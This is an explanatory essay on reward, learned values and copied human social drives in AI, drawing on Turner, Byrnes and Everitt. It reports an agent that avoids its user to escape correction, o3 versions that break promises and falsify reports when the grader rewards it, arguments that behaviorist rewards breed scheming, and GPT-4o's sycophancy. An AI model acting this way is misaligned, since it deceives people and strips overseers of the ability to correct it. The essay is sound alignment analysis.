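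1. The learner imagines a plan.
2. Its value function scores the plan, using what it has learned so far.
3. The learner carries out the plan with the best score.
4. The reward function responds to what happens, and the prediction error corrects the value function.

The reward function has no direct part in choosing the plan. Suppose a drug would give someone a reward of 10, but she has heard what it does to people and assigns taking it a value of −5. Going home has a value of 2, so she goes home and never receives the reward that would raise the −5.

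Her learned values protect her only while she avoids the drug, because taking it would change them. If someone tricked her into taking it, the prediction error would be 15. With a learning rate of 0.25, and ignoring anything that follows the drug, the drug's learned value would rise to −1.25. A second dose would raise it to about 1.6 and a third to about 3.7, after which she would prefer the drug to going home.

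Textbook theorems prove that, under certain conditions, some algorithms always end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, spreads value backwards from every reward, as it spread from the monkey's fruit to the tree. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a drug with a reward of 1,000 on the other side of the world, a hundred steps away, would make a person's present situation worth about 366, and they would set out to get it. Turner points out that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world. For example, they require the learner to try every action, and an AI system that did so even once would soon destroy itself.

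Some agents do aim at reward, however. A planner that uses the reward function to score imagined plans will choose whichever plan scores highest, and most of the simulated birds and thirsty agents planned this way. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, also aims at reward, but he doesn't think real systems are becoming more like it. His essay is mainly about algorithms that adjust behaviour directly from reward, without planning. He expects its conclusion to apply to planners too, though he says the choice of algorithm might matter. So whether a machine with human drives would search for flaws in them depends partly on how its designers build the planner.

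### Avoiding addiction

Many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Byrnes considers this a clear case of learned values overriding reward. Some people go further and take a drug that changes what they find rewarding. An opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids, and an alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes him sick if he drinks. Byrnes says these people are in effect editing their own reward function to match their value function.

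The case is weaker evidence than it appears. Addiction often brings withdrawal, lost friends and early death, so a person who cared only about lifetime reward would also have good reason to refuse the drug. To separate the two explanations, we would need to see whether people turn down something they know would give them more reward overall. Offering them a lifetime of safe, pleasant brain stimulation would be a fair test, but nobody can do that.

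Turner guesses, however, that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza unless they were really hungry. He concludes that people care about pleasure to some extent, and some care a great deal. He expects capable machines to have similar but secondary desires for reward.

Avoiding a harmful reward also requires knowing about the danger beforehand. People who refuse heroin have usually heard about it, but people who took up smoking before doctors understood the danger had no warning. A machine that invented a new superstimulus would have nobody else's experience to learn from, though greater capability might let it predict the effect by studying its own reward function. Turner recommends keeping the reward button away from a machine until it can foresee what pressing it would do, for much the same reason that parents keep addictive drugs away from infants.

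### Wanting the signal and wanting what triggers it

During training, the robot always gets the reward signal when trash is in the can and the button is pressed, so it could learn to want any of the three. If it wants trash in the can, it has no reason to press the button, though it might empty the can in order to refill it. If it wants the button pressed, it might press the button itself or threaten the person who does. Only a robot that wants the signal would be satisfied by changing a number in its own memory.

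The same distinction applies to a desire for approval copied from humans. A machine could want people to think well of it, to see them smile, or to get the internal reward that smiles produce. One that wanted smiles might refuse to tamper with its own circuits but still flatter, drug or frighten people into smiling. Turner's argument gives some reason to expect that a machine won't wirehead, but much less reason to expect that it will resist superstimuli, because a superstimulus triggers the reward, as a smile does, and the machine may have learned to want the trigger itself.

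In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes thinks that a machine that valued human flourishing would not make itself falsely believe that people were flourishing. If a villain threatened to blow up the moon, someone who loved the moon wouldn't convince himself that a paper circle on his ceiling was the moon, because he would judge that plan by his current values, and it would do nothing for the real moon. One response in the discussion was that people deceive themselves in this way all the time.

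### Agents that edit their own drives

A machine that judges plans by its present values may refuse to corrupt its reward function, but it may also refuse to let anyone correct it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds and no rocks, but by mistake its reward function starts by rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds:

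reward = *d* × diamonds in the goal area + *r* × rocks in the goal area

At the start, *d* is −1 and *r* is 1. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also stand on two squares that switch the numbers between −1 and 1. Suppose there is one diamond and two rocks. The table gives the final reward per step for three kinds of agent and the result's value to the designers, counting 1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock.

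| How the agent plans | What it does | Its own reward | Worth to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets both numbers to 1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Judges the future by its present reward function and expects corrections to change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Judges the future by its present reward function but ignores how corrections would change its behaviour | Neither avoids nor seeks the user | 2, or 1 once corrected | −2, or 1 once corrected |

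The second agent never tampers with its numbers, but it does the worst job here. It protects its reward function because a correction would lead its future self to stop collecting rocks. The third agent is safer because it doesn't plan around correction, but it may not come across the user, and it might put itself where it could no longer achieve a corrected goal. Everitt and colleagues' results also depend on assumptions, such as the reward function having no direct effect on the world. If other agents could read a machine's reward function, the machine might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

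An agent that judges plans by learned values might protect a drive that supported what it wanted and remove one that got in the way. People can manage their drives only crudely, by taking pills or staying away from bars, and Byrnes (2025) points out in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that brain surgery is a lot harder than modifying code. A machine might turn down its taste for something harmful. But if it had come to care most about finishing a large project, it might also turn down the compassion that made the project unpleasant, or the satiety that made it stop working.

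If learned values can overrule the drives, part of the case for transfer is undermined. Designers would choose the drives because they expect good values to grow from them, but the machine could override the drives' good effects as easily as their bad ones. Byrnes's main complaint is that designers would find it hard to work out what such a machine would end up trying to do, even after reading its reward function.

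### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

Byrnes describes two kinds of learning that continue throughout a person's life. One updates her beliefs, as when she hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the other updates her desires, as when she tries a new activity and enjoys it. He calls the second kind sculpting because reward gradually shapes desires to fit it.

As the value function comes to match the reward function more closely, it also matches the reward function's errors. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. For example, if a machine's rewards include praise from people, it may end up forcing them to praise it, perhaps by kidnapping their families.

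Designers could let the machine keep learning about the world but stop its desires from changing. Byrnes calls the resulting danger under-sculpting and divides it into a smaller and a larger problem. The smaller problem is that the machine would keep whatever desires it had by then, which might depend on chance or the order of its experiences. A machine that fully maximised its reward would be easier to predict, since its designers could at least study the reward function.

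The larger problem is that desires rest on concepts, and concepts change as the machine learns. Suppose its designers lock in a desire for "human flourishing". New technology may then create situations that fit some parts of that concept and conflict with others. A person would think about the new possibility from several angles and notice how each one felt, consulting innate drives each time. A machine without those drives would have nothing similar to consult. It might choose almost at random, do nothing, or replace the old concept with new ones it didn't care about.

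Copied human drives could help here by giving the machine something to consult, but only if its desires could still change in response. In that case, the flaws in the drives could shape its desires again.

One reader of Byrnes's post doubts that morality depends so heavily on innate drives. People lived alongside slaves for most of history with few objections, and that changed partly because people argued about slavery and passed on new ideas. The reader adds that language models such as Claude already reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes had anticipated something like this. He thinks models handle strange science-fiction cases well because the internet is full of people's reactions to such stories, so these cases aren't really new to them.

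People also disagree about how bad under-sculpting would be. Some expect a machine that schemes and wipes out humanity, while others expect it to make philosophical mistakes that leave a good future less good than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards expecting the worse outcomes but admits that he has no crisp argument for this view.

Stopping changes to a machine's desires at the right moment could work as a compromise if the machine learned the intended desire before the flaws, as a child might learn to like fruit before discovering sweets. Byrnes expects the opposite order in some important cases. A machine may learn not to get caught misleading people before it learns not to mislead them, and stopping then would preserve the flaw. He prefers to limit some changes in desire and allow others, and suspects that human compassion works this way, with learning happening mainly when other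 people are present.

### Which way capability pushes

If desires keep updating, more learning should bring them closer to reward. At a learning rate of 0.25, only about 6% of the gap between something's learned value and its reward remains after ten experiences. A more capable learner may also try more things and generalise better from each one, so it should find more of the flaws in its drives, even without looking for them.

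Foresight, however, can lead a capable learner to protect the values it already has. Byrnes imagines a man leading a long campaign to prevent nuclear war who is offered a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because he would stop campaigning. Byrnes expects powerful AI systems to resist changes to their desires in the same way, because they too would want things about the distant future. He calls this a strong default but not inevitable, because people often welcome changes in what they want and call it growing wiser.

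The outcome may therefore depend on whether the machine meets a flaw before or after it can foresee the effect. If it can foresee the effect first, it might avoid the flaw, as people avoid heroin. If it meets the flaw first, it might come to want what the flaw rewards, and would then use its foresight to protect that desire. Training could easily expose the machine to a flaw before it can foresee the effect. A person can refuse a drug, but developers can put a learner through the same situation thousands of times, and many training methods make it try actions at random. Copied drives might be more reliable in a machine that learned from something like a human childhood than in one that learned from millions of simulated trials.

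When a system stops learning also matters. *Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong essay, notes that a system whose training has stopped only acts on what it has learned, whereas people keep learning as they act. Further experience can't bring a fixed system's desires closer to its reward, but it can't correct them either. The brain-like machines that Byrnes expects would keep learning.

A machine's desires could change for the worse even if it never found a flaw in its reward function. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes lists the possibility that desires about outcomes will eventually squash desires about how to behave, such as a desire to be honest. He thinks a machine would need both kinds.

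### Language models and their graders

AI companies train language models by reinforcement learning, often with automatic graders that score the models' work. A model whose goal is to satisfy the grader will usually behave the same as one whose goal is to do the job. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed accordingly (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

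Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. If each used the marks it had learned the grader preferred, its beliefs about the grader were affecting its behaviour. The researchers repeated this with other matters of style, and also tested cases where the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or with an imaginary European law.

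One study tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more, but the increase was uneven, and results were mixed on two of the four main tests. The model's behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

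Another experiment made a model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then faced a coding task it could finish only with that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
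|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief multiplied the odds of promise-breaking by about two in the early version and by nearly 70 in the late one. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so most of the difference came from the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty. That copy behaved well even though it believed OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task, so its good behaviour apparently depended on what it thought the grader would reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

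Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but three of four tests showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one question of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another. Learning to cheat may make a model more attentive to graders in general, though by very different amounts.

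This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about how it will be scored. It doesn't establish that released models behave this way, because the o3 versions lacked safety training and o3 is no longer a leading model. Most of the tests involved coding, where graders are common and easy to reason about. The method also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

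The results count against the hope that trained systems will ignore whatever scores them. They don't refute Turner's narrower claim, because the models responded to what a grader would approve and nobody offered them the reward signal on its own. His argument also assumed a learner that begins without thoughts about reward. A language model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about them from the beginning. Turner said in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed this case.

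None of these models had human drives, and a grader is quite unlike hunger because it judges the model from outside and the model can form beliefs about what the grader rewards. A machine given the human desire for approval would be more like these models, because people would be its graders and it could learn a great deal about how to please them.

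## Whether compassion and the wish for approval would hold up

Byrnes most wants to adapt compassion and the wish for approval for machines, because a machine with these drives might behave well even when it was too clever for anyone to catch. People can feel ashamed of something nobody saw them do, and can feel compassion without being watched, whereas a grader scores only what a model produces.

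### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes traces both drives to one proposed brain circuit. His "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. "Approval Reward" is the special case in which the friend is thinking about you, so it feels good when she seems pleased with you and bad when she seems annoyed. If the other person is an enemy, the circuit works in reverse and makes their suffering pleasant, a reversal Byrnes would leave out of a machine.

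He gives no equation, but his description amounts roughly to this:

sympathy reward = attention × personhood × friendship × importance × how the person seems to feel

Attention and personhood run from 0 to 1, and friendship is negative for an enemy. Importance measures how much seems to be at stake, which is why an upset boss troubles people more than an equally upset neighbour. Suppose you see a stranger fall in the street, and his pain counts as −8. If attention and personhood are both 1, and friendship and importance are both 0.5, your reward is −2. The reward returns to 0 once he seems to feel better.

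A strong optimizer with only this drive would be alarming, because any way of making people feel good would satisfy it. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a machine that straps everyone to tables and puts them on heroin drips. Byrnes thinks people feel a weak pull in that direction too, and he cites the history of giving lobotomies to unhappy patients. He thinks Approval Reward usually stops them, because people take pride in respecting what others want.

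The two drives would have to be in balance. Byrnes argues that a suitable balance should exist, because an extremely weak Sympathy Reward would have no effect and an extremely strong one would override everything else. But the range of suitable balances could be narrow, and it could shift as a machine gained power. Pride in respecting people's wishes might outweigh the appeal of cheering up one household by drugging its coffee, but not the appeal of cheering up a whole country that way.

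The machine might also keep to society's norms while gradually changing them, until people welcomed the drips. Byrnes considers this danger real but not inevitable. He thinks a machine that took pride in its conduct could notice the pattern and object to it. Human culture drifts partly because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful machine could see where its actions were leading.

### Rewards for thoughts

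Byrnes says that in people, unlike in most artificial learners, a thought alone can bring a reward. Someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment feels the pleasure then.

Byrnes uses spiders as an example. Evolution could build a detector for the sight of a spider, but not for the belief that one is behind the sofa. If the sight alone were unpleasant, people would learn to shut their eyes and feel better. Byrnes thinks learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, prevent this by setting off the same fear when someone thinks a spider is near. In the same way, a person can feel bad about a friend's suffering in another country, or about what a friend would think of a secret theft.

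### Honesty and not getting caught

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions or the state of the world. He says nearly all reward functions in AI research are behaviorist, including those that score a language model's answers. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that such a function can't distinguish a machine that dislikes lying from one that dislikes getting caught.

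Suppose that honesty earns 0, a successful lie earns 2, and a lie that somebody catches costs 10. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, then

expected reward for lying = 2 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* = 2 − 12*p*

A clumsy liar whose chance of being caught, *p*, is 0.25 expects to lose 1 point by lying and learns to be honest, while a better liar with a *p* of 0.05 expects to gain 1.4 and learns to lie, even though both have the same reward function. If shame also subtracts 3 points for every lie, whether or not anyone finds out, the expected reward for lying becomes −1 − 12*p*, which is negative however skilled the liar becomes.

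Designers could set traps by giving the machine chances to misbehave that look safe, and punish it when it takes them. Byrnes doubts that this would change what the machine wanted. He imagines a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished for several escape attempts. During a riot, he finds the guards dead, the gate open and a bus waiting to take prisoners abroad. He would surely board the bus, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but did not stop him wanting to be free.

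Byrnes admits that his argument isn't airtight, because training doesn't always find the strategy that gets the most reward. And not every reward for thoughts is safe. Curiosity, for example, depends on what a learner already knows, so it isn't behaviorist, but Byrnes thinks it makes a machine harder to align.

Some evidence suggests that people dislike doing wrong even when nobody can see it. The Ethics Centre describes experiments in which people roll a die in private and gain by reporting a high number. Reports would average about 3.5 if everyone were honest and 6 if everyone lied as much as possible. People in these experiments do cheat, but only a little.

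Effron, a researcher at London Business School, interprets such results less kindly. He thinks people ask themselves whether they can cheat without feeling like a bad person. If he is right, people do feel an inner penalty for cheating, but they look for ways to avoid it. A more capable reasoner might find better excuses and so cheat more while feeling just as virtuous.

### The button that harms distant aliens

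Byrnes tests his idea with a thought experiment in *Reward Function Design*. Each day an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in the eye of one alien, too far away to ever affect anyone on Earth, and would save 100,000 people from catching HIV. Byrnes presses it. The offers get steadily worse. By the tenth day, the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses, even though nobody would ever know.

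A machine with a behaviorist reward might go through a similar series, getting away with a few small offences, learning that they were rewarded, and moving on to larger ones. Byrnes doesn't do this because he knows about the aliens, and the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant to him.

Because the aliens never appear, a learner that kept correcting its feelings might be expected to stop feeling compassion for absent victims. Byrnes suggests that the brain has a learned detector for other people, which is always working but is updated only when someone sees a face, hears a voice or feels a touch. This would let people learn compassion in company without unlearning it when they are alone.

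The story is a weak test of the drive's strength, since Byrnes gives up only a cup of tea by refusing. People accept a lot of harm to distant strangers when avoiding it would require a large sacrifice. The proposed mechanism could also preserve mistakes. If a machine learned too narrow an idea of who counts as a person and then spent most of its time among other machines, it would have few chances to correct that idea.

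### How far neuroscience supports the account

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) sets out how the circuit might work:

1. Innate detectors respond to a face, a voice or another sign of a person.
2. For a fraction of a second, the brain stops attending to its own bodily feelings.
3. Any feeling it represents at that moment therefore belongs to the other person, and predictors that learned from its own feelings identify it.
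4. The hypothalamus and brainstem turn the result into a reward or punishment, depending on whether the person is a friend and how important the encounter seems.

Approval Reward needs no extra parts, because the detectors respond most strongly when someone makes eye contact or speaks to you, and that person is usually thinking about you at such moments.

Byrnes is sure that innate detectors and learned predictors exist, fairly confident about the brief switch of attention, and much less confident about the compassion circuit built from them. Nobody has found that circuit. He guesses that the signal for "thinking of another person" comes from a cell group in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. He thinks the cells that separate friends from enemies are probably somewhere in the medial hypothalamus, but he can't be more specific.

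Two rat studies provide some support. In one, rats released other rats from restraints, but only when they felt friendly towards them. In the other, rats chose the arm of a T-shaped maze that benefited a companion. Byrnes points out that neither result requires his circuit, because a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. The difference matters for transfer because a drive that responds to squeaks would be much easier to satisfy with a loudspeaker than one that responds to beliefs about how another rat feels.

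A reader of *Social drives 1* worried that Byrnes was adding parts to his model as each counterexample came up, and proposed several experiments. One would measure people's facial muscles as they switched between admiring a rival and condemning him. Byrnes replied that he could easily explain the result whichever way it came out. He knew the danger of inventing explanations after the fact, and described much of his answer as early brainstorming. His doubts about the experiments may be justified, but a theory that can explain either result gains little support from fitting everyday experience.

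The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues instead that empathy needs no special circuit, because a learner that has connected its own pain with feeling bad will naturally extend the connection to other people's pain. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, as when someone likes feta but not tofu. If empathy depended on confusing other people's pain with one's own, a better learner would tell the two apart sooner and stop caring, whereas a drive with its own reward signal should last longer.

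Experience probably shapes empathy. Psychologists at the University of Southern California report in *How the brain learns to care* that emotional rewards can condition people to feel empathy. Designers could use this kind of learning to strengthen a machine's concern for people, but it could also make the machine care about whatever else happened to be present when it was rewarded.

### Cheap ways to satisfy the drives

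A learner can use any factor in the formula for sympathy to feel better without helping anyone. It can also take shortcuts to satisfy a wish for approval. The last column of the table is speculation about what a machine might do.

| Shortcut | What people do | What a capable machine might do |
|---|---|---|
| Look away from suffering | Skip the news about a famine | Give harmful work to a subsystem that reports only results |
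| Stop seeing victims as persons | Think of captives as animals | Plan with figures that never bring a person to mind |
| Create beings that look happy | Tuck in a teddy bear | Surround itself with smiling simulations |
| Win approval by manipulation | Flatter the boss | Brainwash people into adoring it |
| Imagine admirers | Daydream about applause | Simulate an audience |

The simplest way for compassion to fail is for the person to look away. Suppose helping the fallen stranger loses you 1 point in effort and turning your head loses you 0.1, so turning away scores better. Byrnes asks why, then, anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend, and he thinks part of the answer is Approval Reward. If imagining your friends' reactions adds 1 point for helping and takes away 1 for walking past, then helping comes to 0 and walking past to −1.1. Anxiety and love also keep people's attention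 on suffering.

A machine that judged its plans by its present values might well reject a plan to stop caring about people. But it could still learn to avoid thinking about them without planning to, because an unpleasant thought discourages whatever led to it, and so comes up less often. When a reward responds to thoughts, it can make a secret crime feel bad, but it can also teach a machine not to think about its victims.

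People can also keep looking at a victim without responding to him as a person. They may concentrate on his deformities, think of him as an automaton, decide that he is an enemy or unimportant, or persuade themselves that he is doing fine. Byrnes objects to learned graders because a trained classifier gives strange outputs in unfamiliar cases, and he warns that a strong learner will find and exploit them. The same objection applies to the brain's learned detector for people, which is also a kind of classifier. He suggests giving a machine ordinary software for recognising faces and human speech, but a machine whose information about people came mainly from databases would rarely trigger it.

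The opposite mistake is to care about something with no feelings. Byrnes's examples are concern for teddy bears and the efforts of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, to help the company's chatbot LaMDA. Other people have grown attached to AI companions. Toy makers and cartoonists exaggerate the large eyes and round heads that people find appealing in babies, which may be a mild superstimulus for the drive to care. A machine could go much further by tuning artificial faces to the detector that triggers its own compassion.

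But people don't seem to seek out happy-looking things just to share their joy. Byrnes struggles to think of examples, and notes that few films have characters who are happy and successful throughout. He finds that people more often worry about creatures that may be suffering. This suggests that artificial happiness has limited appeal, though nobody has offered people a version as strong as a capable machine could build.

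Other people could also exploit compassion. Someone who knows you care about his feelings can get what he wants by acting upset. A compassionate machine that served millions of users would give many of them a reason to fake distress, and better judgement would help it only if it could tell that the distress was fake.

### Winning approval and imagining it

Approval doesn't always go to whoever does the most good. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes discusses how people often blame those who try to help with a problem but don't solve it completely, and not those who ignored it. He thinks observers use visible distress as a sign of compassion. Someone who weeps on television because she can't do more may get more credit than someone who calmly solves half the problem. A machine that wanted approval could learn to show distress, or to avoid difficult problems.

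A powerful enough optimizer that wanted approval could get it more directly. Byrnes imagines a superintelligence that turns people into adoring fans and then alters their brains so that they can adore it more than any human now could. The altered people would be a superstimulus for its wish for approval. Human leaders have tried something similar with propaganda, but they can't redesign their followers' brains.

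Imagined approval might be less dangerous. Byrnes guesses that many people picture how they look to others thousands of times a day, and get a little reward each time. This is a faint version of the reward from real praise. A machine that could simulate an audience in detail might make the imagined reward so strong that it no longer needed real people. It would then have no reason to brainwash anyone, but also less reason to care what people thought of it.

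Byrnes thinks the ability to enjoy imagined approval is also the source of pride, so designers couldn't simply remove it. Someone who is honest when alone may enjoy a faint sense of how her friends would see her if they knew. People can even care how a fictional character would judge them, which gives them no reason to manipulate the character, since it doesn't exist.

### Many victims and unequal power

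A powerful machine would affect far more people than any human ancestor did. The same reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that compassion doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. People who read about a disaster often go numb unless one victim becomes vivid. An audience seems to work differently, since a roomful of people can be much more frightening than one person. Byrnes replied that a performer can look from one real face to the next, whereas news of a distant earthquake is several steps removed from anything that directly triggers the circuit.

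If he is right, copied compassion might fail where a powerful machine needed it most. In a decision that affected a billion people, the machine would encounter them as a number, and it might respond less to that number than to one crying child. People can partly correct for this by reasoning that a thousand deaths are worse than one. A better reasoner could do so more consistently, if it wanted to. Its drive might supply the concern for people, and its learned values would have to scale that concern to the number affected.

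Unequal power threatens the wish for approval more directly. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says he went back and forth on this problem for a long time, and he presents it as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks wanting approval keeps people honest because they might always get caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. Even a person who is sure nobody will find out may have some of this reaction, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which somebody did. But a superintelligence might become so good at deception that getting caught no longer seemed possible, and it would stop imagining being found out.

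The optimist answers that fear of getting caught can't be the whole explanation. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he will happily disagree with people in public when he knows it will annoy them. He wants to be honest and correct because he takes pride in being that sort of person.

The pessimist also says that people behave badly when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Neither point settles much, because people who gain great power may have wanted it more than others did, so their conduct doesn't show what power alone does to a person. A dictator also depends on soldiers and officials who might turn on him, whereas a superintelligence might depend on nobody.

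Byrnes concludes that a machine could have virtues that survive extreme power, but only if it acquired them in the right way. One way is for the machine to notice what pleases a person it admires and learn to do it. Byrnes distrusts this method because every reward would involve the person showing approval, but only some would involve real honesty, so the machine would probably learn to seem honest.

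The other way starts from something the machine enjoys for its own sake. If it disliked confusion and loved understanding things, it might come to admire people who explained things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing the same. Byrnes believes this is how he became scrupulously honest. He prefers this way but is unsure how it works in the brain, and he concedes that nobody designing an honest machine from scratch would have thought of anything so convoluted. He has not tested it in an artificial learner.

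### Sycophancy in language models

Language models provide a limited test of what happens when a system learns from human approval. Companies collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions to reward the first. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the first model can learn to agree when it shouldn't, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

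In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, days after releasing it, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training signals that limited flattery. Users' approval, like other proxies, was a reasonable guide until training gave it more weight.

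GPT-4o had no innate wish for approval. The ratings came from outside and depended only on its answers, which makes them behaviorist in Byrnes's sense. A machine with Approval Reward could in principle feel ashamed of flattering someone, even when the flattery worked. But people have that drive and still flatter their bosses, so a human version of the reward might not prevent sycophancy.

The episode also provides little evidence about what happens as optimizers get stronger. Byrnes considers this kind of training a weak form of reinforcement learning, since most of a language model's abilities come from learning to imitate text. Developers keep it weak on purpose, because a model optimized too hard for the reward starts producing nonsense, such as the same word repeated.

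GPT-4o's flattery was also easy to see, so OpenAI could correct it quickly. Byrnes worries more about a capable machine that wants people to be pleased with its answers and is asked for a plan to make AI safe. Experts disagree about which plans would work, so at least some of them already find a mistaken plan convincing. The machine could earn their approval with a plan whose flaws they would miss.
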